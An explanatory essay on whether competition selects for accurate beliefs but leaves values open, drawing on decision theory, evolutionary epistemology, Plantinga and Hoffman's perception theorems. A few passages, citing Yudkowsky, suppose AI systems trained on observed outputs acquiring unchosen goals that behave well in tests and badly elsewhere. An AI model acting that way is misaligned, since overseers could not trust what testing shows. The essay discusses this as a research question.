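# Does competition between AI systems select for accurate beliefs but leave their values open?

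## What does it mean to select for beliefs but not for values?

Competing animals, traders, firms and AI systems differ in what they believe and what they want. On a common view, competition selects for accurate beliefs but not for particular values. Agents who are wrong about the world make mistakes that put them at a disadvantage, so the survivors' beliefs move towards the truth. Nothing similar pushes the survivors' goals in one direction, so they may end up wanting almost anything. If this view is right, a long contest between AI systems would leave some that predict the world extremely well and pursue aims nobody chose. Parts of the view come from David Hume's eighteenth-century account of desire, from evolutionary biology and from the economics of markets. Whether it holds depends on what counts as a belief, a value and a success.

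### Beliefs, values and choice

A belief has to match the world to be true, whereas the world has to come to match a desire for the desire to be satisfied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes this as a difference in "direction of fit". On a dry day, it is a mistake to believe that it is raining but not to wish that it were. Hume wrote that a desire lacks "any representative quality", meaning that it is not a copy of anything and so cannot be a bad copy. Philosophers still dispute whether direction of fit can define belief and desire, and Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject the attempt. The everyday distinction does not depend on that dispute. A thirsty man walks to the fridge because he wants a drink and believes there is one inside, and he would not go if he had only the desire or only the belief.

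A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to get something else. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) uses the phrase "for its own sake" to distinguish intrinsic value, but philosophers often use that term for what really is good, while the question here is only what an agent in fact wants. Instrumental values depend on beliefs. For example, a patient who wants a medicine for the sake of health will stop wanting it on learning that it does nothing, but will still want to be healthy. A process that corrects beliefs will therefore correct instrumental values too, so the claim that competition leaves values open can only be about final values.

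Decision theory gives the standard account of how beliefs and values combine into action. Its rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs, and the utilities represent its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. The scale is arbitrary, since with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4 and the traveller would make all the same choices. The Stanford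 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk-aversion and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to expected utility theory, but the theory is still the clearest way to see that an action depends on both beliefs and values.

### Accuracy and calibration

Here, an accurate belief is one that assigns probabilities close to the true ones. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the believed probabilities are from the true ones. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) is the believed probability, the relative entropy is the sum over all outcomes of p(x) × ln[p(x)/q(x)]. It equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

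Calibration is a weaker property. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the days on which the forecast was 70% rain, it rained on about 70%, and likewise for every other number the forecaster uses. An example in Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, shows how far the two can come apart. Rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days; another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, separates them at once, and a variant in which the forecaster says 75% and 25% is instructive too:

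| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Brier score | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.29 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell when it will rain. The one who says 75% and 25% has spotted the pattern but states it with too little confidence, so the forecasts are miscalibrated but much closer to the truth. Foster and Hart also cite a theorem Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998, which shows that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by following a mechanical procedure that uses no knowledge of meteorology. A contest that rewarded only calibration would therefore not necessarily select forecasters who understood the weather.

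### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must survive or reproduce more than others (differential success). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, prefers Lewontin's later wording because the 1970 version required success itself to be heritable, which is more than the argument needs. If tall individuals have more children than short ones in a single generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height brings no advantage after that.

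Lewontin pointed out that the conditions for selection require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. The conditions do not require scarcity either, so "competition" in this sense need not involve a struggle over anything. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

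Four kinds of competition matter for the question of beliefs and values:

- In natural selection, organisms inherit dispositions to perceive, learn and want, and success means descendants.
- In a market, traders with different beliefs and tastes bet against one another or invest, and success means a growing share of the wealth. (In the standard model, among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate beliefs end up holding nearly all of it.)
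- In contests such as games, wars and negotiations, each agent's environment includes opponents who adapt to what it does. An agent's values can then affect its success through the way others respond to them.
- With AI systems, developers decide which models to train further, copy or retire, and customers decide which ones to pay for.

Markets fit Lewontin's scheme a little loosely, because wealth can move between traders without any trader having offspring. Godfrey-Smith discusses a biological parallel he calls culling, in which one type dies of disease more often than another and nothing reproduces. He leans towards seeing culling as part of evolution by natural selection, but not the whole of it. "Selection" is used more broadly here to mean any process in which some variants survive, grow or get copied more than others because of their traits, including deliberate choice by developers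 and customers. Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology, though it may matter a good deal to which traits win.

Success in these settings consists of descendants, wealth, victories or adoption, rather than true beliefs. True beliefs can help an agent get these things, and any argument that selection favours accuracy has to depend on that help.

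### The asymmetry at its strongest

All agents act in the same world. A fisherman, a smuggler and a machine that wants only to count grains of sand on a beach all need to know when the tide comes in, and each will do worse at its own goal with the wrong tide table. Foster and Hart (2026) make this idea precise in *Proper Calibeating*. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to every pair of forecast and outcome, and it is proper if stating the true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty. Suppose an agent facing a decision under uncertainty chooses the best action according to a forecast, and the penalty is the resulting loss of utility. This always gives a proper scoring rule, whatever the agent's utility function, because an agent with the true probabilities picks the action that actually has the highest expected utility, and an agent with other probabilities can do no better.

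We can judge a forecast by how far it is from the true probabilities, but there is no equivalent standard for a utility function. With perfect information, an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand would count them more efficiently, but it would not discover that its goal was a mistake.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky states the contrast bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022): "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." But he sees "unbounded degrees of freedom" in the choice of a utility function. His main concern is gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, but he expects the same of natural selection. Evolution optimised human ancestors for reproduction and nothing else. Their descendants came to understand the world well enough to reach the Moon, but they did not come to value reproduction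 above everything else, as their invention of contraception shows.

Foster and Hart's result is consistent with some errors being harmless. A false belief that leads to the same action as the true one does no harm in that decision, and when an error does harm, the amount depends on what the agent wants. Values can even determine which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts and compare them under two proper scoring rules. One series does at least as well as the other under the quadratic rule, on which the Brier score is based, but does worse under the second rule. Two people with different aims could therefore disagree about which forecaster to hire, although both would prefer the true probabilities to either forecaster's.

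### Possible minds and surviving minds

People who think competition leaves values open often cite the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Under the thesis, an agent with nearly any level of that skill could have nearly any final goal, including counting the sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever. The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, though Bostrom argues that it could hold even if Hume was wrong.

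The important word is "possible". Bostrom's thesis says which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, and a footnote spells out that the possibility is a logical one. It does not say how often each combination will arise or how long it will last, and his own examples bear this out. A mind with an urgent wish to be stupid is possible, but if it can alter itself it may not stay intelligent for long. Intelligent aliens could in principle want anything, yet since they would have evolved, Bostrom expects many of them to care about food, injury, predators and offspring. (He argues separately, under the name of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means.)

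Bostrom also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday. Bostrom is right that such a man could still be a superb planner, as the orthogonality thesis allows. But where agony usually comes with injury, a population of such planners would shrink relative to a population of ordinary ones.

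So the thesis counters one opposing argument, that sufficiently intelligent agents would all arrive at the same goals by thinking, but it cannot show that competition does not select for values. Which goals survive is a separate question, and the answer can depend on the kind of competition.

### Selection acts on behaviour

Competition selects agents by what they do, whether the pressure comes from predators, prices, opponents or customers. What an agent does depends on its beliefs and values together, which is the main complication for any claim that competition selects for one and not the other.

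Two foragers, Ana and Ben, find a bush of berries. Ana knows that a berry is poisonous with probability 0.1. She weighs the harm of poison at 20 and the gain from a good berry at 1. The expected harm of eating is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the expected gain is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she leaves the berry alone. Ben wrongly thinks the probability of poison is 0.5, but he minds poison less and weighs the harm at only 2. His expected harm is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and his expected gain is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so he leaves the berry alone too.

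Ana and Ben now have the same chance of being alive tomorrow, so selection favors neither of them as long as this is the only choice they face. The same is true of anyone else whose belief multiplied by their aversion outweighs the expected gain. Infinitely many combinations of belief and aversion meet this condition, with beliefs that range from accurate to wildly wrong.

The example also shows a gap between Foster and Hart's theorem and survival. Ben's error leaves him worse off by his own standards. At the true probability of poison, eating would bring him an expected gain of 0.9 against an expected harm of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so by abstaining he gives up 0.7 in expected utility. But selection depends on how his choices affect his survival, not on his utilities. If a poisonous berry really does twenty times as much damage to a forager's prospects as a good one adds, abstaining is the right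 policy for staying alive, and Ben's overestimate of the risk makes up for how little he minds being poisoned.

Training an AI system has the same limit. Yudkowsky observes that current methods adjust a system according to its observable outputs, and that nobody has a general way to install a particular inner property or check that it is there. His claim that reality does not push back on goals therefore covers only goals that produce good behaviour in the cases tested and bad behaviour elsewhere. A goal that produced bad behaviour during the tests would meet resistance, just as a wrong prediction does.

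Competition can favour a value, select against it, or do neither. It favours a value that leads agents to act in ways that help them outcompete others, as a wish to protect one's young does in many animals. It selects against a value that leads agents to act in ways that put them at a disadvantage, as Parfit's man would. A value is neutral if it makes no difference to survival or growth, so that its share of the population stays the same or changes only by chance. For example, two investors with the same beliefs, patience and attitude to risk might differ only in that one spends a fixed share of income on stamps and the other spends the same share on old coins. Their fortunes would grow at the same rate, so competition between them would not favour either hobby, however long it lasted.

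## Does natural selection favour true beliefs?

Natural selection seems to favour true beliefs when mistakes are dangerous, but a creature could survive with many false beliefs if none of them led it into danger. An animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit is less likely to survive and reproduce. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. (Induction is inference from past cases to new ones, such as expecting water to quench thirst tomorrow because it did today.) His remark doesn't cover most animals, which are right about some things and wrong about others.

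### Inherited knowledge

Evolutionary epistemology studies knowledge as a product of evolution. The psychologist Donald Campbell named the field in 1974, but one of its main ideas goes back to a 1941 paper by the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Immanuel Kant had held that the mind brings categories such as cause and effect to experience, rather than learning them from it. Lorenz agreed that each individual has such categories from birth, but argued that the species had acquired them through natural selection. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* recounts, he compared the brain to a horse's hoof. A foal has hooves before it touches the ground, and they suit the steppe because its ancestors ran there. Lorenz thought that the mind's picture of the world similarly matches the real world, though only in part, and that inborn expectations can be wrong.

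A hoof, however, suits the ground without describing it, so it is neither true nor false. The comparison alone therefore does not show that a brain suited to its surroundings must hold true beliefs about them.

Campbell described a general mechanism called blind variation and selective retention. Variants arise without foresight about which will work, the environment eliminates those that fail, and the rest persist. He found this pattern at ten levels, from bacteria to science. A bacterium drifts about until it happens on food. A bat sends out sounds and listens for the echoes, so it can detect a cave wall without flying into it. Campbell called such shortcuts vicarious selectors, because they stand in for more harmful or wasteful trials. He considered newer shortcuts more efficient than older methods, but not necessarily more accurate. Late in life he stopped counting every adaptation as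 knowledge and applied the word only to vicarious selectors. This excludes an adaptation like the hoof but still includes echolocation, which works only if the echoes vary with the position of the wall.

### Evolving minds and evolving theories

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a similar account of science. In his view, scientists make bold conjectures, test them and discard the ones that fail, rather than deriving theories from observations. A theory that has passed every test so far may fail the next one, but knowledge grows as the worst theories disappear.

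Lorenz made a claim about brains, and Popper made one about theories. The philosopher Michael Bradie distinguished these two research programmes in 1986, and Gontier and Bradie (2021), in *Evolutionary Epistemology*, trace how both have grown since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the success of one programme would not support the other. Natural selection could have shaped the brain even if theories change in some different way, and theories could compete as Popper described even if the capacity for science were an accidental by-product.

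Natural selection also differs from competition between scientific theories in what it favours. It favours accuracy only when accuracy leads to more descendants, so a physicist with a badly mistaken theory of the early universe can still have many children. But other scientists can test the theory's predictions and reject it if they fail. Competition between theories can therefore select directly for accuracy, although the philosopher Stephen Toulmin pointed out that scientists also accept and reject ideas for social reasons.

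Some later evolutionary epistemologists reject the idea that organisms adapt to a ready-made world. These critics stress that animals partly build their own surroundings, as beavers do with dams, Gontier and Bradie explain. On this view, knowledge has to work within those surroundings and need not match an independent world. But a beaver still has to judge correctly where the water will flow, or its dam will leak.

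### Success without truth

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued against the idea that evolution guarantees reliable reasoning. He rejected its two assumptions, that evolution produces minds close to the best possible and that the best minds for survival are those with mostly true beliefs. Chance can spread a trait through a population, and the best variant may never arise. Even when selection works perfectly, it favours reproductive success, which true beliefs don't always increase, because some errors do more harm than others. An animal with plenty to eat loses little by shunning a safe food, but it may die from eating a poisonous one. A rule that is too quick to classify food as poisonous will produce more false beliefs than a balanced rule, but it may also lead to more descendants. A more accurate rule may also take too much time or energy to apply.

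Similar pressure could affect vision. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives more often as a result.

A simple model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes it possible to calculate when detecting the state of the world is worthwhile. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a "sea moss" that grows spines when it detects a chemical from predatory sea slugs. The spines are costly, and detectors make mistakes. If a needless set of spines has one cost and a missing set has another, following the detector is better than never growing spines when:

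hit rate / false-alarm rate > (probability of no slugs × cost of needless spines) / (probability of slugs × cost of missing spines)

Suppose slugs are around 10% of the time, the detector is right 80% of the time whether or not they are there, and needless spines cost 1. The average cost of each policy then depends on how bad it is to meet a slug without spines:

| Cost of missing spines | Never grow spines | Always grow spines | Follow the detector |
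|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Following this detector is the best strategy only if the harm from missing spines is between 2.25 and 36. Below that range the animal does better never growing spines, and above it, always having them. With a detector that is right 95% of the time, the range widens to about 0.5 to 171. Greater accuracy therefore makes a detector useful in more situations, but in some it still brings no advantage, even if the detector itself uses no resources.

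Stich's argument is strongest when beliefs are simply true or false. An accurate probability combined with a strong aversion to poison can produce the same caution as a false belief, as with Ana and Ben, and selection then favours neither over the other.

### Plantinga's argument

Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, drew a more drastic conclusion from the same gap between truth and success. His evolutionary argument against naturalism, first published in 1993, concerns people who accept evolution and also think that there is no God or anything like God. It has four main steps:

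1. Selection acts on behaviour, so it can affect beliefs only through what they lead animals to do.
2. If beliefs have no effect on behaviour, or their content has none, selection cannot favour true ones. If their content does matter, a false belief can still lead to the right behaviour when it goes with a suitable desire.
3. The probability that evolution without God would produce reliable minds is therefore low, or at least unknown.
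4. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including their belief in evolution without God.

Plantinga's best-known example is Paul, a prehistoric man who meets a tiger. Paul thinks the tiger is a big friendly cat and wants to pet it, but he also believes that the way to pet it is to run away. He survives just as well as a man who knows that tigers are dangerous.

Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied in 1998 that Plantinga had not shown that such combinations would be as common or as useful as true beliefs. Selection can act only on variants that arise. The philosopher Evan Fales added that the human brain uses a lot of the body's resources, which would be hard to explain if it produced mostly false beliefs. Paul's story suggests another difficulty, because a man who believes that the way to pet an animal is to run away from it will never tame a dog. He could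 hold a different false belief about dogs, but he would then need others for goats, horses and children.

This reply does not rule out every false belief. Plantinga also imagined a tribe who think that everything is a witch. They believe that one witch is good to eat and that another, with stripes, will attack them. If there are no witches, nearly everything they believe is false, but they expect the same events as anyone else. Their probabilities for being eaten, finding water or catching a fish could all be exactly right, so their relative entropy on these questions would be zero. Selection favours accurate expectations about events that affect survival, but it can fail to correct a false theory of what the world consists of.

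The reply also assumes, as decision theory does, that the content of beliefs affects behaviour. Whether it does on a naturalistic view is a question in the philosophy of mind, which facts about tigers or dogs can't settle.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators have tried to prove that selection works against true perception. In their interface theory, perception is like a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder on the screen may be in different places on the hard drive, and the folder is useful because it hides this. Hoffman thinks that perception may hide even more, and that space and time could be features of the interface.

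Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, consider an animal that must choose between foods or territories, which it can distinguish only by the signals they send to its senses. Several states of the world can produce the same signal. The animal knows the probability of each state given the signal, and it knows the fitness payoff of each state, which is fixed. Two strategies compete:

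- "Truth" finds the most probable state for each signal, looks up that state's payoff, and chooses the signal with the highest one.
- "Fitness-only" averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

Their worked example has three foods and two signals:

| Food | Payoff | Probability given signal 1 | Probability given signal 2 |
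|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

Truth takes signal 1 to mean food B, worth 4, and signal 2 to mean food C, worth 3, so it chooses signal 1. The average payoff from signal 1 is 1/13 × 20 + 9/13 × 4 + 3/13 × 3 = 5. Fitness-only chooses signal 2 because its average payoff is 1/5 × 20 + 1/5 × 4 + 3/5 × 3 = 6.6. Truth loses because it ignores the one-in-five chance that signal 2 means the food worth 20.

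Fitness-only picks the highest average payoff by definition, so Truth's favourite can never have a higher one. Prakash and colleagues conclude that in a large population Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction whenever the two strategies have different favourites. They estimate that, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, this happens with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of signals the animal can distinguish. That is 0.5 for five signals, 0.8 for eleven, and almost 1 for a thousand. The estimate treats the two favourites as unrelated, which makes sense only if each signal can come from many states with very different payoffs. If each signal could come from just one state, the strategies would always agree.

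The name "Truth" is also misleading. Both strategies start with the same correct probabilities, but Truth keeps only the most probable state and acts as if it were certain. After signal 2, it ignores two foods that turn up 40% of the time. An animal that really was certain would assign those foods a probability of zero, and its relative entropy would be infinite. Fitness-only wins because it uses all the probabilities. So the theorem shows that acting on accurate probabilities beats acting on a best guess, much as expected utility theory would predict.

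Hoffman's group can reply that a real animal does not need the probabilities. They included the probabilities to make the comparison between the two strategies fair, and they doubt that perception involves inference about an objective world. An animal might have an inborn preference for signal 2 and no beliefs about foods A, B and C. As long as the payoffs stay the same, it will do exactly as well as an animal that knows the probabilities.

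But suppose the animal has eaten all the food A it needs, so more of it is worth nothing, while B and C are still worth 4 and 3. Signal 1 is now worth about 3.5 on average and signal 2 only 2.6. An animal that knows the probabilities will switch to signal 1, but one with only the inborn preference will not. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem covers changing payoffs too, because at any moment both strategies face the same payoff function. This is correct for the strategies they compare, but Fitness-only can work out the new averages only because it still has the probabilities. An animal without them would need a separate inborn preference for every change in its needs.

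### One pair of eyes, many goals

A second argument from Hoffman's group is about whether perception preserves order, for example by making larger amounts look larger. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) imagine a creature that eats "stuph" and sees only two shades of grey. If more stuph is always better, the creature benefits from seeing one shade for large amounts and the other for small ones. If a medium amount is best, it benefits more from seeing one shade for medium amounts and the other for both extremes, although it then can't tell too little from too much. Real needs are often like the second case, as with oxygen, where humans can die from too little or too much.

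They prove that as the number of possible amounts and payoffs grows, the share of payoff functions that preserve order, meaning that the payoff never falls as the amount rises, shrinks towards zero. With three amounts and three payoff values, 10 of the 27 possible functions preserve order. With eleven of each, only about one in 800,000 does. But the calculation gives equal weight to every possible function, including those that jump up and down at random, whereas in nature similar amounts of a thing usually have similar effects.

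The same paper notes that payoffs depend on the animal, its condition and what it is doing. Eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala but are no use to a well-fed one that is looking for a mate. A single koala therefore has many payoff functions, and it uses the same eyes for all of them.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, base their reply to Hoffman on this point. They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty water. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty, so for egg-laying the frog could see both kinds of bad water as the same colour. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best ones live in fresh water. A frog that cannot tell fresh water from very salty water will often go hungry. It could avoid this problem if its vision changed with its goals, but Berke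 and colleagues argue that perception mostly does not change in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

They tested the idea with simulated evolution, using a set-up much like that of the earlier simulations by Hoffman's group. A resource came in eleven amounts, and each agent saw every amount as either red or green. A colour scheme counted as "veridical" if it kept the amounts in order, with all the reds on one side and all the greens on the other. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents with random colour schemes, about 99% of which were not veridical. In each of 100 rounds, an agent saw between two and eleven options. It knew the current payoff function, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and chose an option of that colour. Its colour scheme stayed the same whatever the payoff function.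 Agents then had offspring in proportion to their total payoff, with a 0.1% chance that any one colour would flip. Each simulation ran for 1,500 generations.

| Number of different payoff functions | Simulations in which the commonest perception was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, Berke and colleagues largely reproduced the result of Hoffman's group. The few veridical winners mostly arose by luck, when the best amounts lay near one end of the scale. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents in the final generation divided the scale as evenly as possible, into one group of five amounts and one of six.

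The variety of an animal's goals matters as well as their number, so veridical perception can evolve without thousands of goals. A second set of simulations used only two payoff functions. When these were almost identical, 90% of the simulations ended with non-veridical perception. When they overlapped by about half, 91% ended with veridical perception, and when they overlapped by only a tenth, all did.

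These results depend on several assumptions. An animal with more separate channels of perception than goals could devote one channel to each goal and distort them all. If payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next, no colour scheme would have an advantage. Psychologists also still disagree about how far goals can alter perception. "Veridical" is a modest standard here, since an agent can meet it while seeing eleven amounts in only two colours. The simulations show that varied goals favour perception that preserves the order of amounts, not that evolved beliefs are accurate in detail.

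### The berries again

Ana and Ben, the foragers from the earlier example, show why using a belief for more than one purpose matters. Ana correctly puts the probability that the berries are poisonous at 0.1, and Ben puts it at 0.5 but minds poison less, so both refuse to eat them.

Now suppose foragers can also use poisonous berries to make arrow poison. A poisonous berry is worth 1 for this and a good one is worth nothing. Gathering each berry takes effort worth 0.3, and nobody can tell beforehand which kind it is. Ben thinks half the berries are poisonous, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 a berry and starts picking. In fact only one in ten is poisonous, so his average result is 0.1 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.2, a loss. Ana uses the true probability and leaves the berries on the bush. If these numbers match the effects on survival, selection now favours Ana.

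Ben could get by with another unusual value. If he thought arrow poison was worth only 0.2, he would expect 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from each berry before costs, the same as Ana, and he would stop gathering. But if he then found a frog whose poison always works and costs 0.5 to collect, he would refuse a gain of 0.5 because he undervalues poison. A false belief and an odd value can cancel out in one decision, but this is much harder when an agent reuses them in different combinations.

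Selection can act against values in the same way. A third forager, Cara, knows the true probability but is so fond of arrow poison that she values it at 5. She expects to gain 0.1 × 5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per berry, so she gathers them, and her prospects of survival fall by 0.2 per berry, just like Ben's. Selection therefore works as strongly against her value as against his belief. But Ben fails by his own standards, while Cara gets what she wants and accepts the lower chance of survival.

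### Which beliefs selection makes accurate

Animals cannot perceive everything, so it matters which distinctions they make. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examines a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, in which the task is to name the first digit. An agent that can only tell the first two states from the last two is always right. Another agent confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states exactly. It has more information about the world, 1.5 bits on average compared with 1, but is right only 75% of the time.

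If making distinctions carries no penalty, adding a new one to those an agent already makes never lowers its best possible score. In a complete count of 135 such additions, the score rose in 90 cases and stayed the same in 45. If distinctions do carry a penalty, the number of tasks matters. For the first-digit task alone, recognising all four states would add to the penalty without improving the agent's answers. But suppose an agent is equally likely to have to name the first digit, name the second, or say whether the two differ. If it can respond differently in each task, it will always be right with full information, but right only two thirds of the time if it can recognise just the first digit. Recognising the second digit as well therefore raises its overall score as long as the added penalty is less than 1/3 of the score for a correct answer.

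*Between Interface and Truth*, a mathematical paper from 2026, similarly concludes that when agents use one fixed way of perceiving for all their tasks, selection favours exactly the distinctions those tasks require. (Related theorems exist for AI agents that can pursue many goals.) So a belief is most likely to become accurate if an animal uses it for many different purposes and often finds out, through some loss, when the belief is wrong.

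Beliefs about where things are fit this description well. An animal uses them to find food, escape from predators and get home, and the results come quickly. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a paper about bees and bats, concludes that in vision "fitness needs truth". Even Peacocke's prey animal, which sees a predator as closer than it is, might misjudge a jump across a stream if it underestimated every distance in the same way. The same reasoning applies to beliefs about weight, speed and what usually follows what.

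Selection puts much less pressure on a belief to be true if the belief serves only one purpose, as the frog's view of salt water would if it only ever laid eggs there. Berke and colleagues suggest that Hoffman's theory might be right about a dung beetle, which may have only one goal for its ball of dung. Pressure is also weak when an error has no consequences, or has them too late to affect anyone's survival. For most of human history, people could believe that the sun went round the earth without having fewer descendants, because they planted and harvested at the same time of year either way. Selection can favour false beliefs about oneself even when they are in constant use, since overconfidence may impress a rival. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that selection shaped moral attitudes for reasons unrelated to whether they were true.

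## When does competition reward false beliefs?

Competition rewards false beliefs only where the same kind of error helps repeatedly. A single false belief can save someone's life by luck. Stich imagined a man, Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies in a crash. If Harry had thought it left at 8:45, he would have survived. But people who get departure times wrong don't generally live longer, so selection doesn't favour that kind of error. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) searched human psychology for errors that selection would favour. They accepted only one kind, people's flattering views of themselves and those they love.

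### Tests for an adaptive misbelief

The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett first separate false beliefs caused by a damaged mind from those that healthy people form. Some people with dementia, for example, come to believe that their reflection is a stranger who follows them around. Healthy people form false beliefs because others lie to them or because they lack time or evidence. Most of these beliefs do no good, and evolution has not got rid of them. An adaptive misbelief, by contrast, is a false belief that benefits its holder because of its content.

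McKay and Dennett set three tests for whether evolution rewarded a false belief. The belief must have regularly helped its holders in the evolutionary past. They must actually believe it, not just act cautiously. And the help must come from the belief itself, rather than from a useful system that produces false beliefs as a by-product. Car wing mirrors illustrate the third test. Some make other vehicles look farther away than they are, but drivers benefit from the wider view that comes with this error, not from the error itself.

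A delusion can comfort someone without giving them more descendants, so the comfort doesn't show that natural selection favours such delusions. For example, one musician who was paralysed in a car accident was convinced that his former partner was still faithful to him, although she had cut off all contact and begun a new relationship. The belief may have protected him from despair.

Placebos fail as an example of competition rewarding false beliefs for another reason. A sham pill can speed up recovery, and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that this happens because the body saves resources by holding back its immune response until help seems near. Signs of help were usually reliable when this system evolved. A sham pill triggers it with a false sign, so the false belief in the pill is a by-product of the system.

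Belief in watchful gods is harder to judge. It might stop people from cheating when being caught would hurt them more than cheating could help them. In one experiment, students cheated less on a computer task after hearing that someone had recently noticed a ghost in the room. But the researchers did not record which students believed in ghosts, and a passing feeling of being watched could have had the same effect. McKay and Dennett at first rejected religion as an example, but after reading other researchers' comments they accepted that some religious beliefs might turn out to be adaptive misbeliefs produced by cultural evolution.

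### Caution without false beliefs

The most influential argument that false beliefs can be useful is error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced in 2000. Haselton and Nettle (2006) developed it into a general account of human bias in *The Paranoid Optimist*. They argue that selection favours minds that make the less harmful mistake more often, as in Stich's example of an animal that avoids safe food. For example, people judge that an approaching sound will reach them sooner than it will, and being ready too early is safer than being ready too late.

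Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Fleeing when there is no predator wastes energy, a loss of 1, while ignoring a predator brings a loss of 99. If the probability of a predator is p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × 1 from fleeing and p × 99 from staying, so fleeing is better whenever p is above 0.01. If predators cause 2% of rustles, the expected loss is 0.98 from fleeing and 1.98 from staying. An animal that knows this probability will flee from every rustle, including the 98% with no predator, so it looks paranoid even though its beliefs are accurate.

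Haselton and Nettle give a similar example in which there are nine sticks for every snake, and missing a snake can be up to 50 times as bad as jumping away from a stick. If it is 50 times as bad, an animal should react as if it had seen a snake even when the evidence fits a stick five times better. They call this adopting the belief that there is a snake, by which they mean "behaving or reasoning as if" it were true. An animal can behave that way without holding the belief, because jumping becomes worthwhile once the probability of a snake reaches about 2%.

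McKay and Efferson make this objection in detail in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010). Behaviour alone can't show what someone believes, because two people with different beliefs can be equally cautious, as Ana and Ben are with the berries. People also look both ways before crossing a quiet road even when they don't believe a car is coming.

A false belief that exaggerates risk can harm an animal that is already cautious enough. Suppose the animal in the grass learns to recognise a kind of rustle that comes from a predator only 0.2% of the time. The average loss is then 0.198 from staying and 0.998 from fleeing. An animal that overestimates every risk tenfold will put this one at 2% and run, losing 0.8 more on average than if it had stayed. It counts the danger twice, once in its belief and once in the weight it gives to being eaten.

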